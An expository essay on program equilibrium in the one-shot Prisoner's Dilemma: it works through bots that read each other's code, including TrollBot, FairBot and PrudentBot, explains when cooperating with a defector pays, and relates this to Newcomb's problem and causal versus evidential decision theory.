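# When it pays to cooperate with a program that defects: TrollBot, Newcomb's problem and choosing by policy

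## One-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas between programs

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's source code. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that can read its opponent's code can work out how the opponent would treat a third program, and base its own move on that. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple example called TrollBot, which cooperates only with players that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. A player that expects to meet enough TrollBots therefore gains by cooperating with the defector, even though the defector never cooperates in return. This reproduces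 Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the choice.

### The payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get credit for discovering the game, at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The story about two prisoners came from Albert Tucker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the four payoffs T, R, P and S. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (temptation), and the cooperator gets S (sucker). Two cooperators get R (reward) each, and two defectors get P (punishment) each. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) sets these payoffs to 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cell below gives the player's payoff first and the opponent's second.

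| | Opponent cooperates (C) | Opponent defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates (C) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects (D) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent cooperates, defecting brings 3 points and cooperating brings 2. If the opponent defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defection is worth one more point either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. "One-shot" means that the players meet once, so they have no later round in which to reward cooperation or punish defection. The payoffs must also include everything the players care about, such as any harm that defecting does to a player's reputation.

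The argument compares the two entries within a single column, so it assumes that the opponent's move is the same whether the player cooperates or defects. That seems safe for two people in separate cells, but it can be false for two programs that have read each other's code.

### Programs that read each other

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a game in which two people each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the table above gives the resulting scores. A program that never halts counts as playing a default move, such as D. Programs may also refer to their own code, if necessary by quining, the standard trick for making a program reproduce its own text. Below, X(Y) = C means that program X cooperates against program Y.

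Two of the possible entries ignore their input altogether. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects:

```
CooperateBot(X): return C
DefectBot(X): return D
```

If these were the only entries, reading source code would change nothing and the old argument would stand. But a program can also be a file that other programs compare with something, a double role that Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces to John von Neumann's early work on computers. CliqueBot makes use of it. It cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else:

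```
CliqueBot(X): if X = CliqueBot then return C, else return D
```

Suppose a player must choose a program to submit against CliqueBot. DefectBot would earn 1 point, since CliqueBot defects against it. CooperateBot would earn 0, and a copy of CliqueBot would earn 2. Defecting against a cooperator would still earn 3, but no program can do that to CliqueBot, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and those copies cooperate too. The player's choice of program determines CliqueBot's move as well as the player's own.

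Two CliqueBots therefore form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program, and no player can do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs. Oesterheld credits the CliqueBot idea to a 1984 manuscript by Preston McAfee and to Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later rediscovered it.

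Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players could reach and that gives each of them at least the amount to which the others could hold that player down. The proof extends CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which lists each player's part in the outcome and a punishment for anyone who submits something else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gave the podcast host Daniel Filan an example in which one side always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the full-time cooperator averages 1.2, which is still better than mutual defection, so a program equilibrium can sustain this outcome. Two DefectBots are an equilibrium too. Program equilibrium therefore makes mutual cooperation possible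 between self-interested players, but not the only stable result.

A player might be said to choose either an act or a policy. An act is what the player does in one match. A policy is the full rule for what it does against every opponent and in every situation. CliqueBot follows the same policy when it plays D against DefectBot and C against a copy of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction when it describes a conditional strategy, in this setting, as "a deterministic algorithm defining a kind of player" and contrasts it with an intention that a player forms as a move. Source code fixes a program's policy, so an opponent that reads the code can respond to any part of that policy, including what the program would do in other matches.

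Which policy earns most depends on the playing field, meaning the opponents a program will meet and how many there are of each kind. Filan once entered a tournament between programs in which entrants could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that he should have entered one serious program and two supporting programs that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else. The supporting programs would have lost badly, but they would have improved the field for the program he bet on.

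### Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's version and McAfee's would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula of recursion theory. One extra comment in the code would also make two otherwise identical copies defect. The obvious fix is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. That works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but two programs built this way would simulate each other forever and never return a move.

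FairBot replaces simulation with proof. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(X): if PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C] then return C, else return D
```

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and "PA ⊢ s" means that PA proves the statement s. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can also prove statements about what a program returns and about what PA itself proves.

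A system is sound if it proves only truths, and the results below assume that PA is sound. A sound system is also consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. An inconsistent system is useless here because it proves every statement. PA does not prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. If PA is sound, that axiom is true, so PA+1 is also sound, and it proves some things that PA does not.

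DefectBot never cooperates, so if PA is sound, it contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects against it. Yet PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only if PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do and PA cannot.

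Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot meets this condition because it never cooperates, and CliqueBot meets it because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. FairBot meets it because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent cooperates, and its proof system is sound. CooperateBot is exploitable because it cooperates with every opponent.

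Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this result is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has code that makes the first move, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and all of them got it wrong at first when they had no hints.

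The reason is Löb's theorem, by which PA proves s whenever it proves "if s is provable in PA, then s is true". PA therefore proves this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, though one might expect it to do so for every s. For example, let s be the false statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to saying that PA is consistent, and PA could prove it only if it also proved 0 = 1.

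Let s be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Here the opponent is also FairBot, so if PA proves s, then s is true. PA can prove this implication from FairBot's code, and Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves s. So the proof that each FairBot looks for exists, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found this argument, and Barasz and colleagues published it with his permission.

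Two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code differs. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From their code, PA can prove that A is true if B is provable, and that B is true if A is provable. A proof of "A and B" would give proofs of both, so PA can also prove that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate. A FairBot in BASIC and a FairBot in the notation of recursion theory would therefore cooperate, where the two CliqueBots failed.

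This reasoning doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. As Oesterheld remarked to Filan, C and D are only labels in the logic. By the same theorem, a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against its copy. FairBot does well because it looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates.

No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether PA proves it, so FairBot as defined above is not strictly a program. Critch's paper limits the search to proofs of at most a given length, and proves a version of Löb's theorem under which two such programs still cooperate if the limit is large enough. Searching up to that limit may take far too much computation to be practical, as Barasz and colleagues concede. They also call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and they answer "no, not yet" to whether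 intelligent agents will in fact cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Filan prefers to read the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. Nobody has shown that it does in general, but the later arguments rely on the exact version about proofs.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. It scores 2 in that match when defecting would have brought 3 at no risk. PrudentBot closes the gap with a second test. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and if, in the stronger system PA+1, it can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot:

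```
PrudentBot(X): if PA ⊢ [X(PrudentBot) = C] and PA+1 ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = D] then return C, else return D
```

CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's first test but fails the second. It cooperates with DefectBot, so a sound system can't prove that it defects, and PrudentBot defects and takes the 3 points. FairBot passes the second test because PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. The first test then has the same circular form as before, so Löb's theorem again yields mutual cooperation. The same holds for two PrudentBots. If the second test used plain PA, FairBot and PrudentBot itself would fail it for the reason given above, and PrudentBot would defect against the programs it was designed to cooperate with.

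Barasz and colleagues think it is right to defect against CooperateBot, and they argue from a deliberately silly example. A man with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect his friends. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. One can choose payoffs that make this a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus as a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the man should go out to benefit the virus. Much of the world "cooperates" in this sense without reacting to anybody's policy.

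Oesterheld is less sure, at least where the opponent has a clever author. In the interview he describes someone who picks at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with players that cooperate with CooperateBot. The second program would punish a player that defects against CooperateBot because it seems safe. Whether defection is wise then depends on how often such checks occur across the field of opponents, not on the individual match. They hardly ever occur when the opponent is a virus or a water bottle (Filan's example), but they may be more common when the opponent is a program written by somebody who has read the literature.

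He also doubts that PrudentBot checks the right thing. A player would like to know whether the opponent would stop cooperating if the player defected, but PrudentBot checks how the opponent treats DefectBot. Still, a program of this type needs some indirect check if it is to cooperate provably with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program decides only by what PA proves about the opponent's behaviour towards that program itself, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it must cooperate with CooperateBot too. In both matches the opponent's cooperation is provable, so the program has the same information about both opponents and can tell them apart only by checking how they treat some other program.

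Here are the points that each program on the left earns against each program along the top:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On a field with one program of each kind, PrudentBot comes first with 9 points. CliqueBot and FairBot have 8, DefectBot 7 and CooperateBot 4. Adding two more CliqueBots is enough to put CliqueBot ahead of PrudentBot, 12 to 11. Cooperating with DefectBot isn't worthwhile in any mixture of these five programs. A player that does so gets 0 from that match instead of 1, and it also loses PrudentBot's cooperation.

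## TrollBot, which rewards cooperation with a defector

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that defect against DefectBot. TrollBot applies the opposite rule. Barasz and colleagues define it as the program that cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

```
TrollBot(X): if PA ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = C] then return C, else return D
```

LaVictoire, who announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, says the name is a joke and that nobody would write such a program to win at the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper includes TrollBot because an opponent that treats CooperateBot better than it treats PrudentBot makes it hard to say what the best program would be.

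TrollBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent, a program whose choice depends only on provable facts about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards simpler modal agents. TrollBot uses one such fact, about how the opponent behaves towards DefectBot. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents too. CliqueBot isn't, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself that behaves identically.

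The result of a match between two modal agents depends only on the logical formulas that define them. The entry *Modal combat* in Arbital, an online reference work, gives TrollBot's formula as TB(x) ↔ □x(DB), where □ means "PA proves that". LaVictoire and colleagues describe a computer program that takes two such formulas and works out which agents cooperate. TrollBot's formula is simple enough that we can work out its matches by hand.

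### TrollBot's matches

PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Both programs get 2 points.

When TrollBot meets DefectBot, it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates with a copy of itself. That statement is false, so if PA is sound, it cannot prove it. TrollBot therefore defects, and since DefectBot always defects, both get 1.

FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PA has no proof that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, and TrollBot defects against FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that TrollBot cooperates with it, finds none, and also defects, so it gets 1 point. CliqueBot, which defects against both DefectBot and TrollBot, also gets 1 point.

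TrollBot and PrudentBot also defect against each other. TrollBot meets one of PrudentBot's two conditions for cooperating, because PA+1 can prove that TrollBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects only because TrollBot doesn't cooperate with it.

Arbital leaves it as an exercise to determine whether TrollBot cooperates with itself, and the answer is no. TrollBot cooperates with a second TrollBot only if PA proves that TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot. Given TrollBot's code, PA would have to prove that it contains a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot never cooperates, so a proof that it does would make PA inconsistent. TrollBot therefore cooperates with itself only if PA proves its own inconsistency, which a sound system never does. Two FairBots can cooperate because their moves depend on each other, but each TrollBot's move depends on a match with DefectBot,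 which has a fixed result.

TrollBot therefore fails the test that it applies to other programs.

It also matters that the test requires a proof. Consider a program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. DefectBot never cooperates, so this program cooperates with DefectBot. But PA can't prove that it does, for the same reason that PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. TrollBot therefore defects. The program then cooperates with TrollBot, since PA has no proof that TrollBot cooperates, and so it gets 0 points against both DefectBot and TrollBot.

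Such cases arise only for idealised programs that can search through infinitely many proofs. If an ordinary program halts and returns C, a record of its steps can serve as a proof that it does. But an ordinary TrollBot would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and it would defect against any player whose cooperation with DefectBot required a longer proof.

### Cooperating with DefectBot and defecting against TrollBot

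TrollBot's move depends on how the player would treat DefectBot, and nothing in its code refers to the player's move against TrollBot itself. A player that has met TrollBot's condition for cooperating can therefore exploit it by defecting, which earns 3 points instead of the 2 for cooperating.

Here is a modal agent that does this. Call it ContraryBot. It cooperates exactly with those programs that it can prove defect against CooperateBot:

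```
ContraryBot(X): if PA ⊢ [X(CooperateBot) = D] then return C, else return D
```

DefectBot provably defects against CooperateBot, so ContraryBot cooperates with DefectBot. PA can prove this too, since the proof only requires finding and checking the short proof about DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates with ContraryBot. TrollBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so ContraryBot can't prove that TrollBot defects against CooperateBot, and it defects against TrollBot. ContraryBot gets 3 points and TrollBot gets 0.

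ContraryBot does badly elsewhere. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so ContraryBot defects against FairBot, and FairBot defects in return. ContraryBot and PrudentBot also defect against each other. PrudentBot does defect against CooperateBot, but ContraryBot searches for proofs only in PA, and PA can't prove this. If PA+1 were inconsistent, it would prove the false statement that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot would then cooperate with CooperateBot. Ruling this out takes a system that can prove PA+1 consistent. Barasz and colleagues use PA+2, which is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

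A program written for a known field can do better. ListBot, as one might call it, compares its opponent's code with a list of two programs:

```
ListBot(X): if X = DefectBot or X = FairBot then return C, else return D
```

PA can verify these comparisons, so it proves that ListBot cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot cooperates back. PA also proves that ListBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with ListBot, and ListBot defects against TrollBot. ListBot also scores 3 points against CooperateBot.

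ListBot compares text, so it is as fragile as CliqueBot. A modal agent can avoid this weakness and still make the same choices as ListBot on a field of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots, PrudentBots and TrollBots. The agent cooperates with X if PA proves that X defects against CooperateBot. Among these programs, PA can prove this only of DefectBot. The agent also cooperates if PA proves that X cooperates with both CooperateBot and FairBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. Only FairBot meets all three requirements. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and TrollBot defects against FairBot.

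### No program can win cooperation from both TrollBot and PrudentBot

TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with X only if PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. PA+1 proves everything that PA proves. If a program X met both conditions, PA+1 would prove both that X cooperates with DefectBot and that X defects against it, so PA+1 would be inconsistent. Therefore, no program can get both TrollBot and PrudentBot to cooperate with it.

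The conflict between TrollBot and PrudentBot lies in the player's policy, not in any single match. The player meets them separately and can make a different move against each. But both respond to the player's move against DefectBot, and the policy can contain only one such move.

Some programs can't get either TrollBot or PrudentBot to cooperate. One is a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. TrollBot defects against it because it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 can't prove that it defects against DefectBot, just as PA can't prove this of the original FairBot. Barasz and colleagues point out that if PrudentBot checked for defection against DefectBot in a much stronger system than PA+1, it would cooperate with more programs and still never cooperate with one that defects against it. Even then, no program could get both PrudentBot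 and TrollBot to cooperate, because their conditions are incompatible in any sound system.

FairBot creates no such conflict. It looks only at the player's move against FairBot, so ListBot can win cooperation from both FairBot and TrollBot.

Arbital draws the related conclusion that no unexploitable program can win cooperation from every opponent that would cooperate with somebody. TrollBot would cooperate with CooperateBot, for example, but winning its cooperation requires cooperating with DefectBot. DefectBot defects in return, so any program that wins TrollBot's cooperation is exploitable. This does not show that unexploitability is a bad property, but unexploitable programs must go without TrollBot's cooperation, and how much they lose depends on how many TrollBots there are.

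### A field with k TrollBots

Suppose the field contains one CooperateBot, one DefectBot, one FairBot, one PrudentBot and k TrollBots. An entrant plays each of them once, including any program of its own kind. The table gives the entrant's points from each match and its total.

| Entrant | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Each TrollBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 + 2k |
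| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 + k |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 + k |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 + k |
| TrollBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 + k |
| ContraryBot | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 + 3k |
| ListBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 + 3k |

These totals come from applying the programs' published definitions, and the code above for ContraryBot and ListBot, to each match rather than running a tournament.

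With no TrollBots, PrudentBot leads with 8 points and CooperateBot comes last with 4. Each TrollBot adds 1 point to PrudentBot's total and 2 to CooperateBot's, so they tie at 12 when there are four TrollBots, and CooperateBot is ahead when there are more. CooperateBot still gives up a point by cooperating with the other CooperateBot and gets nothing from PrudentBot. It overtakes PrudentBot because enough of its opponents are TrollBots, which reward it for cooperating with a defector.

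Comparing CooperateBot with PrudentBot makes cooperating with DefectBot seem to lose more points than it does, because CooperateBot has other faults. ListBot doesn't have those faults. It ties with PrudentBot at 9 points when there is one TrollBot and beats it 12 to 10 when there are two. Even ContraryBot, which needlessly fails to reach mutual cooperation with FairBot, scores 11 with two TrollBots.

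PrudentBot's total is also the most that any program can earn on this field if it defects against DefectBot. Such a program can get at most 3 from CooperateBot, and it earns 1 from DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot cannot be exploited, so it can get at most 2 from each, through mutual cooperation. TrollBot defects against every program that defects against DefectBot, so the program can get at most 1 from TrollBot. The maximum is therefore 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + k, which is PrudentBot's total.

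The same reasoning shows that a program that cooperates with DefectBot can't beat ListBot. It gets at most 3 from CooperateBot, 0 from DefectBot, at most 2 from FairBot, at most 1 from PrudentBot, which defects against it, and at most 3 from each of the k TrollBots. The most it can earn is therefore 3 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 3k, which is ListBot's total. So once k exceeds 1, the best policy on this field includes cooperating with DefectBot, and any policy that defects against DefectBot earns less. This holds for all possible programs, not only those in the table.

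ListBot still loses a point against DefectBot, getting 0 when it could have had 1, while DefectBot gets 3. ListBot's lead comes entirely from its matches with the TrollBots.

TrollBot, as an entrant, always finishes 3 points behind PrudentBot. It changes which policy is best for others without doing well itself.

### The threshold for any such field

The argument extends to any number of each kind of program and to any payoffs that make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The next table compares the best score a program can get from each opponent under the two policies towards DefectBot.

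| Opponent | If the player defects against DefectBot | If it cooperates with DefectBot | Change from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | T | T | none |
| DefectBot | P | S | loses P − S |
| FairBot | R | R | none |
| PrudentBot | R | P | loses R − P |
| TrollBot | P | T | gains T − P |

PrudentBot reaches every score in the column for defecting, and ListBot reaches every score in the column for cooperating, so the player really can have each set of scores together. Let k be the number of TrollBots, d the number of DefectBots and m the number of PrudentBots. Adding up the changes, cooperation with DefectBot pays when

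k(T − P) > d(P − S) + m(R − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 this becomes 2k > d + m, so each TrollBot offsets the loss from any two DefectBots or PrudentBots. In the field above, d and m are both 1, which gives k > 1, as before. The numbers of CooperateBots and FairBots make no difference, because neither program responds to how the player treats DefectBot.

The condition doesn't cover fields that include CliqueBots. CliqueBot gives its best result only to exact copies of itself, and an exact copy of CliqueBot can't also copy ListBot's choices.

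Most of the points lost by cooperating with DefectBot can come from PrudentBots. On a field with one DefectBot and twenty PrudentBots, the player gives up 1 point to DefectBot and 20 points from lost cooperation with the PrudentBots, so it takes eleven TrollBots to make cooperating with DefectBot worthwhile. Cooperating can be worthwhile even when d is zero, because TrollBot's condition is about what the player would do against DefectBot, whether or not the player ever meets one. If the field has no DefectBots or PrudentBots, a policy of cooperating with DefectBot loses no points, and a single TrollBot is enough to make it worthwhile.

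The condition depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as the number of each bot. If S drops from 0 to −10, the condition with one DefectBot and one PrudentBot becomes 2k > 12, and the player needs seven TrollBots instead of two. If instead T rises from 3 to 10, one TrollBot is enough, because exploiting it earns 9 points more than mutual defection. Neither change affects the order T > R > P > S, so the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma and defection still dominates within each match.

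A player might also be unwilling to exploit TrollBot, or might lack the code to do so. If it cooperates with TrollBot, it gets R instead of T, and each TrollBot is worth only R − P. With the usual payoffs that is 1 point where it was 2, so on the field with one program of each other kind the player needs more than two TrollBots. For CooperateBot the hurdle is higher still. It beats PrudentBot when

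k(R − P) > c(T − R) + d(P − S) + m(R − S),

where c is the number of CooperateBots. The added term c(T − R) is what it loses by not exploiting them. The last term has grown from R − P to R − S because CooperateBot keeps cooperating with PrudentBot while PrudentBot defects. On the field above, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 + 2, which is why CooperateBot needs more than four TrollBots.

Opponents can create the same kind of trade-off without involving a defector. A reader's comment on LaVictoire's announcement describes a series of programs called pseudo tit-for-tat. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates the player against the level below and copies the player's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot and PrudentBot defects back. The same mutual defection occurs at every higher level.

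Suppose a field has one program at each level from 0 to n. PrudentBot gets 3 points from level 0 and 1 from each of the others, a total of 3 + n. CooperateBot gets 2 from every level, a total of 2 + 2n, which is more once n is at least 2. As the comment says, a player has to give up points at some level to gain at the higher ones. CooperateBot does this at level 0, where it gets 2 points instead of the available 3. With TrollBot, the player gives up a point against a program that never cooperates. This feels more perverse, but the player is still accepting a loss against one opponent to gain against another.

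### When the player does not know the field

So far we have assumed that the number of opponents of each kind is known, but the player's author will usually have to guess. The total score is a sum over matches, so the expected total depends only on the expected number of each kind of opponent, and the same threshold applies with expected numbers in place of exact ones. Cooperating with DefectBot raises the expected total when the expected number of TrollBots times (T − P) exceeds the expected number of DefectBots times (P − S) plus the expected number of PrudentBots times (R − P).

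Suppose that the field certainly contains one of each of the four other programs, and that there is a one-in-four chance of ten TrollBots and otherwise none. The expected number of TrollBots is 2.5. ListBot gains 2 points over PrudentBot for each TrollBot, so its expected gain is 5 points, more than the 2 it loses by cooperating with DefectBot. In total, ListBot scores 36 if the TrollBots appear and 6 if they don't, an average of 13.5. PrudentBot scores 18 or 8, an average of 10.5.

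ListBot still scores lower than PrudentBot three times out of four, so the better choice depends on the author's goal. ListBot is better for an author who wants the highest average score. An author who has bet on submitting the higher-scoring of the two programs should choose PrudentBot, because the average doesn't affect the bet and PrudentBot scores higher in the likelier case.

Expected counts also give a lot of weight to unlikely fields with very many TrollBots. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 200 TrollBots gives an expected number of 2, which is above the threshold of 1 on this field. The best policy then depends on whether the author thinks the chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and it may be hard to find evidence to settle this. The calculation assumes that the number of TrollBots doesn't depend on the player's policy. If authors write more TrollBots because players give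 in to them, the player must use the number of TrollBots expected under each policy.

A player may also be unsure which opponent it faces. LaVictoire and colleagues suggest studying agents that have only probabilistic beliefs about each other's code. Suppose the opponents can read the player's code exactly, but the player can't tell a TrollBot from a DefectBot and so must treat them alike. If it cooperates with both, it gets 2 from each TrollBot where ListBot would get 3, and its best total on the field above is 6 + 2k. If it defects against both, as PrudentBot does, it can still get PrudentBot's total of 8 + k. Cooperating with both therefore gives the higher total once k exceeds 2.

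A player that can't read its opponents' code and doesn't choose randomly has to make the same move in every match, so it can only be CooperateBot or DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 4 + 2k against this field and DefectBot earns 6 + k, so here too cooperation is the better policy once k exceeds 2.

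## How the TrollBot field reproduces Newcomb's problem

A player that cooperates with DefectBot gives up a point in that match but finishes ahead overall if the field has enough TrollBots. Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since 1969, has the same structure. In it, people who turn down a sure thousand dollars usually end up far richer than people who take it.

### Newcomb's problem

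William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published an article on it in 1969. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) includes Nozick's restatement of the problem and his comments on letters from *Scientific American* readers.

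Box 1 contains $1,000, and box 2 contains either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box 2. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted this one. If it predicted that the player would take only box 2, it put the million there. If it predicted that the player would take both or let a random event decide, it left box 2 empty. The player knows all this. In later versions, box 1 is usually transparent, and box 2 is called "the opaque box".

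A strong argument for taking only the opaque box is that it pays more on average. Suppose the being predicts correctly 90% of the time. A player who takes one box has a 90% chance of the million, worth $900,000 on average. A player who takes both has a 90% chance of $1,000 and a 10% chance of $1,001,000, which averages $101,000.

There is also a strong argument for taking both boxes. The being has already acted, so the million is either in the box or not, and nothing the player does now can change that.

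| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either column, so it dominates taking one. Nozick imagines that the opaque box is transparent on its far side and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. Whatever that person sees, the player would get $1,000 more by taking both.

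Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The other 22 proposed ways of cheating or thought the conditions, or the predictor, were impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. The Wikipedia entry *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Some of the letter-writers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor, but Nozick points out that a two-boxer expects to leave with only $1,000. The two-boxer thinks the million was never on offer to somebody who chooses that way, and that leaving the thousand behind would not have helped.

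### Causal and evidential decision theory

The disagreement led philosophers to distinguish two theories of rational choice. Both rate an act by the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, but they use different probabilities.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, calculated using the probability of each state of the world given that one performs that act. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends taking one box.

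Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, so it ignores any correlation between the act and things the act can't influence. Let p be the player's probability that the million is in the box. The choice has no effect on the earlier prediction, so CDT uses the same p for both acts. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes whatever p is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this solution to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978.

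Nozick had once suggested a simpler repair, which was to use dominance only when the player's act and the state of the world are probabilistically independent. That would rule out the argument for two boxes. He gave up this repair because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of a painful inherited disease, or T, who didn't carry the gene. People who inherit the gene also tend towards scholarly work because of it. The man would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father, so he decides to play baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice of career can't change who his father was. He concluded that dominance fails only if the act influences the state, and he thought it still applied in Newcomb's problem.

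### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. To show this, he changes the prisoners' rewards. Each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each receives $1 million only if the other declines the thousand. Each prisoner's possible winnings are the four amounts in the table above. Taking the thousand counts as defecting and declining it as cooperating.

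One difference seems to remain. In Newcomb's problem I get the million if the being predicts that I will decline the thousand, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma I get it if you, my fellow prisoner, decline yours. Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction either, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could justify one. The best such process would be to put a replica of me in the same situation and see what it does. Replicas can be more or less accurate, and another person in the same situation is a rough replica. Your choice could therefore be used to predict mine, and each of us faces a Newcomb problem.

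Lewis would take the thousand in both cases, however similar the two prisoners are. His argument implies that anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar prisoner, but it doesn't settle which choice is right.

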